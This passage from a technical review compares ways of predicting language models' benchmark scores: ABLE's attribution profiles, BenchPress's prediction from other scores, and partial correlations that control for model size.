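Here *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model, and *S*_c is the log-probability of the option. The gradient ∇*S*_c measures how *S*_c would respond to small changes in *e*ₜ. Its product with *e*ₜ estimates how much log-probability the option would lose if *e*ₜ shrank to zero. If "cannot" has an attribution of 2 for "penguin", the estimate is that removing "cannot" would make that answer about seven times less likely. The estimate treats the model as linear, so it can be far off for a change this large.

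They build a profile from the attributions in four steps.

1. They calculate attributions for 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks, without using the correct answers.
2. Because models split text into different tokens, they divide each token's attribution equally among its characters and add up the characters of each word. Every model then has one number for each combination of word and option, about 100,000 in all.
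3. They compress these into 256 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between models.
4. They use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict leaderboard scores from the 256 numbers.

The collection includes 239 open models from 24 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Since a profile has more numbers than there are models, an ordinary regression could fit the known scores perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out one model at a time, fit the regression to the rest, and predict the missing model's score. The table shows how well the predicted rankings matched the real ones.

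| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation without that benchmark's questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| HellaSwag | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| MMLU | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.822 | not applicable |
| WinoGrande | 0.860 | 0.837 |

Four of the five benchmarks also supplied questions for the profiles, so the last column shows predictions made without any questions from the benchmark being predicted. Removing these questions hardly affected the predictions. The remaining questions still had the same multiple-choice format, so the result may not extend to tasks such as writing a program.

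Wang and colleagues also compared ABLE with two methods that use only outputs, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's. ABLE averaged 0.63 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for a method based on the probabilities each model assigns to a set of texts and 0.49 for PhyloLM, which measures how similar a model's outputs are to those of other models. This is the best evidence among these studies that using more than outputs helps to predict scores. However, ABLE can also work without access to the weights, because a tester can estimate attributions by deleting words and recording how the probabilities change. Wang and colleagues tried this on the Llama-2 family and found similar relationships between the models.

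Leaving out one model is a weak test when many of the models are related. The collection deliberately includes models that developers made by further training the same base model, and in a separate test ABLE classified whether two models had a documented relationship with 87 percent accuracy. For one pair, UNA-SimpleSmaug-34b and Luminex-34B-v0.2, the weights in a typical layer differ by less than one part in ten million. If the regression includes both, leaving one out still leaves a near-copy whose score is an excellent predictor of the missing score. The regression could therefore do well by detecting a model's family and predicting that family's usual score. A stricter test would leave out every Llama model, fit the regression to the other families, and predict the Llama scores.

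### Predicting scores from other scores

Internal measures also need to be compared with methods that use no internal measurements. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents one such method, BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. The paper uses published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover only 23.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

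BenchPress first applies the transformation log[*s*/(100 − *s*)] to percentage scores, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, it then predicts

*x̂* = *x̄* + (*x̄*ₘ − *x̄*) + (*x̄*_b − *x̄*) + *u*ₘ₁*v*_b₁ + *u*ₘ₂*v*_b₂,

where *x̄* is the overall average, *x̄*ₘ is the model's average and *x̄*_b is the benchmark's average. The last two terms adjust for models that are relatively better at some kinds of benchmark than others. Suppose a model usually scores 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the adjustment for a coding benchmark is 0.2. The prediction is then 1 standard deviation above that benchmark's average, which BenchPress converts back into an ordinary score.

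When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, or 7.8 percent of the true score. For comparison, they note that different test software can change a model's score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points. BenchPress also ordered 84 percent of pairs of models correctly on a benchmark, and 92 percent of pairs with scores at least 5 points apart. ABLE ordered 73 to 79 percent of pairs correctly on four benchmarks. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the models differ and BenchPress was given the true score of one model in some of the pairs.

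Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 models that were new to it. For each one, they gave it data only on models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's scores, and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error, because they counted the revealed scores as predictions with no error. For example, if a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, the median error is the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

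This is a high standard for internal measures to meet. BenchPress covers leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders usually can't record, and needs only a few ordinary tests. Internal measures would have the clearest advantage for a model with one score or none, because BenchPress would have little data to use.

In groups of models tested on the same benchmarks, one factor explained 78 to 90 percent of the variation in published scores, and two explained more than 91 percent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the main factor as general capability. A measure that tracks this factor will correlate with nearly every benchmark, so ABLE's five high correlations are closer to one finding than to five independent ones.

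### Size as a common cause

Larger models usually take more computation to train, and both size and training change a network's internals as well as its scores. An internal measure can therefore correlate strongly with scores without adding anything to the parameter count. Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly the measure *m* and the score *s* are related among models of the same size *z*:

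*r*(*m*, *s* | *z*) = [*r*(*m*, *s*) − *r*(*m*, *z*) · *r*(*s*, *z*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*m*, *z*)²] · [1 − *r*(*s*, *z*)²]}.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An internal measure correlates with a benchmark score at 0.85, which looks impressive. But size correlates at 0.90 with the score and at 0.90 with the measure. The partial correlation is then

(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21.

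Size alone explains 81 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the measure raises this to only about 82 percent. If the measure had correlated with size at 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would have been 0.89, and the measure would have been very useful. The measure's correlation with scores is 0.85 in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the measure adds beyond size.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether model size explained the correlation between entropy and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The correlation was −0.80 before they controlled for size and −0.29 after, which was not statistically significant. Entropy had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Effective rank and the participation ratio were less closely correlated with size, at −0.41 and −0.51, so size is less likely to explain their correlations with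 benchmarks, but testing that properly would take far more than eight models.

Wei and colleagues don't report a partial correlation for Diff-eRank, but their figures for the OPT models are enough to calculate one. On OpenBookQA, the correlation between Diff-eRank and accuracy is 0.86, but it falls to −0.10 after controlling for the logarithm of the parameter count. On PIQA, it falls only from almost 1 to 0.90. Five models are too few to show which result is typical, and even the partial correlation of 0.90 isn't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues' models range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, but they don't compare ABLE with a prediction from size, so some of ABLE's success could come from detecting model size.

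Controlling for model size doesn't control for all the effects of training. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model trained on ten trillion tokens takes about ten times as much computation as one of the same size trained on one trillion. Smaller models can also outperform larger ones, as on IFEval, where Qwen-3B scored 64.7 percent and Mistral-7B 55.0 percent. A partial correlation that remains after controlling for size might therefore reflect training computation, which developers often don't publish.

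Correcting for model size can also hide a real effect. If larger models do better partly because they represent inputs more compactly, then compactness helps explain their scores, and the correction obscures this. That is a problem for someone studying why models improve, but not for someone who wants to replace a benchmark and only needs to know whether the measure improves on predictions made from size alone.

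Models from the same family raise a similar problem, because they share data, architecture and training methods. None of these four papers fits a measure to some families and tests it on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closest by hiding all the other models from the same provider, such as the other GPT models when predicting a GPT model. They found no significant increase in error at their threshold of *p* < 0.01, but one of the two *p*-values was 0.011, so a small effect is quite possible. BenchPress also still had half of the model's own scores. Tests on new models matter too, because the trend in agreement with vision models largely failed to hold for newer language models.

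### Measures fitted to scores and measures fixed in advance

A measure fitted to benchmark scores is easy to interpret, because its output is a predicted score on a particular benchmark, but it also has that benchmark's faults. If leaked answers have inflated many models' scores on MMLU, a regression fitted to those scores predicts inflated scores, and a correct prediction of how the models would score without the leak would count as an error. ABLE's attributions don't depend on scores, but the step that turns them into a ranking does. BenchPress likewise predicts the scores that developers and leaderboards would report, rather than the results of a carefully controlled test.

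Effective rank, entropy and the participation ratio are defined without reference to any benchmark, so leaked answers can't distort them in this way. But their definitions also don't specify which values are good. Researchers learned from benchmark scores that compact activations tend to go with better models, and the direction can easily change, as the reversals in the OPT models' first layer and in the summary of effective rank show. Even if the direction were well established, it would only allow models to be ranked, since a participation ratio of 0.02 doesn't correspond to any particular ability.

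Neither kind of measure would reveal much about an ability that no benchmark tests. If a language model had learned to read musical notation and nobody had written a test for it, a regression from ABLE's profiles couldn't predict a music score, because it would have no other models' music scores to learn from. BenchPress has the same limitation, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. The unfitted profiles might show the model is unusual, but only if its knowledge of music affected how it answers the 1,200 questions, which seems unlikely.

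A measure fixed in advance has a better chance, provided that the inputs include musical notation. The activations for notation might be much more compact in this model than in others of the same size. That could mean that the model can interpret the notes, or only that it detects the format and processes all such texts alike. To find out which, the researcher would have to write questions about the music and mark the answers, as Chakraborty and colleagues did when they turned their measures of confidence and spread into two new tasks.
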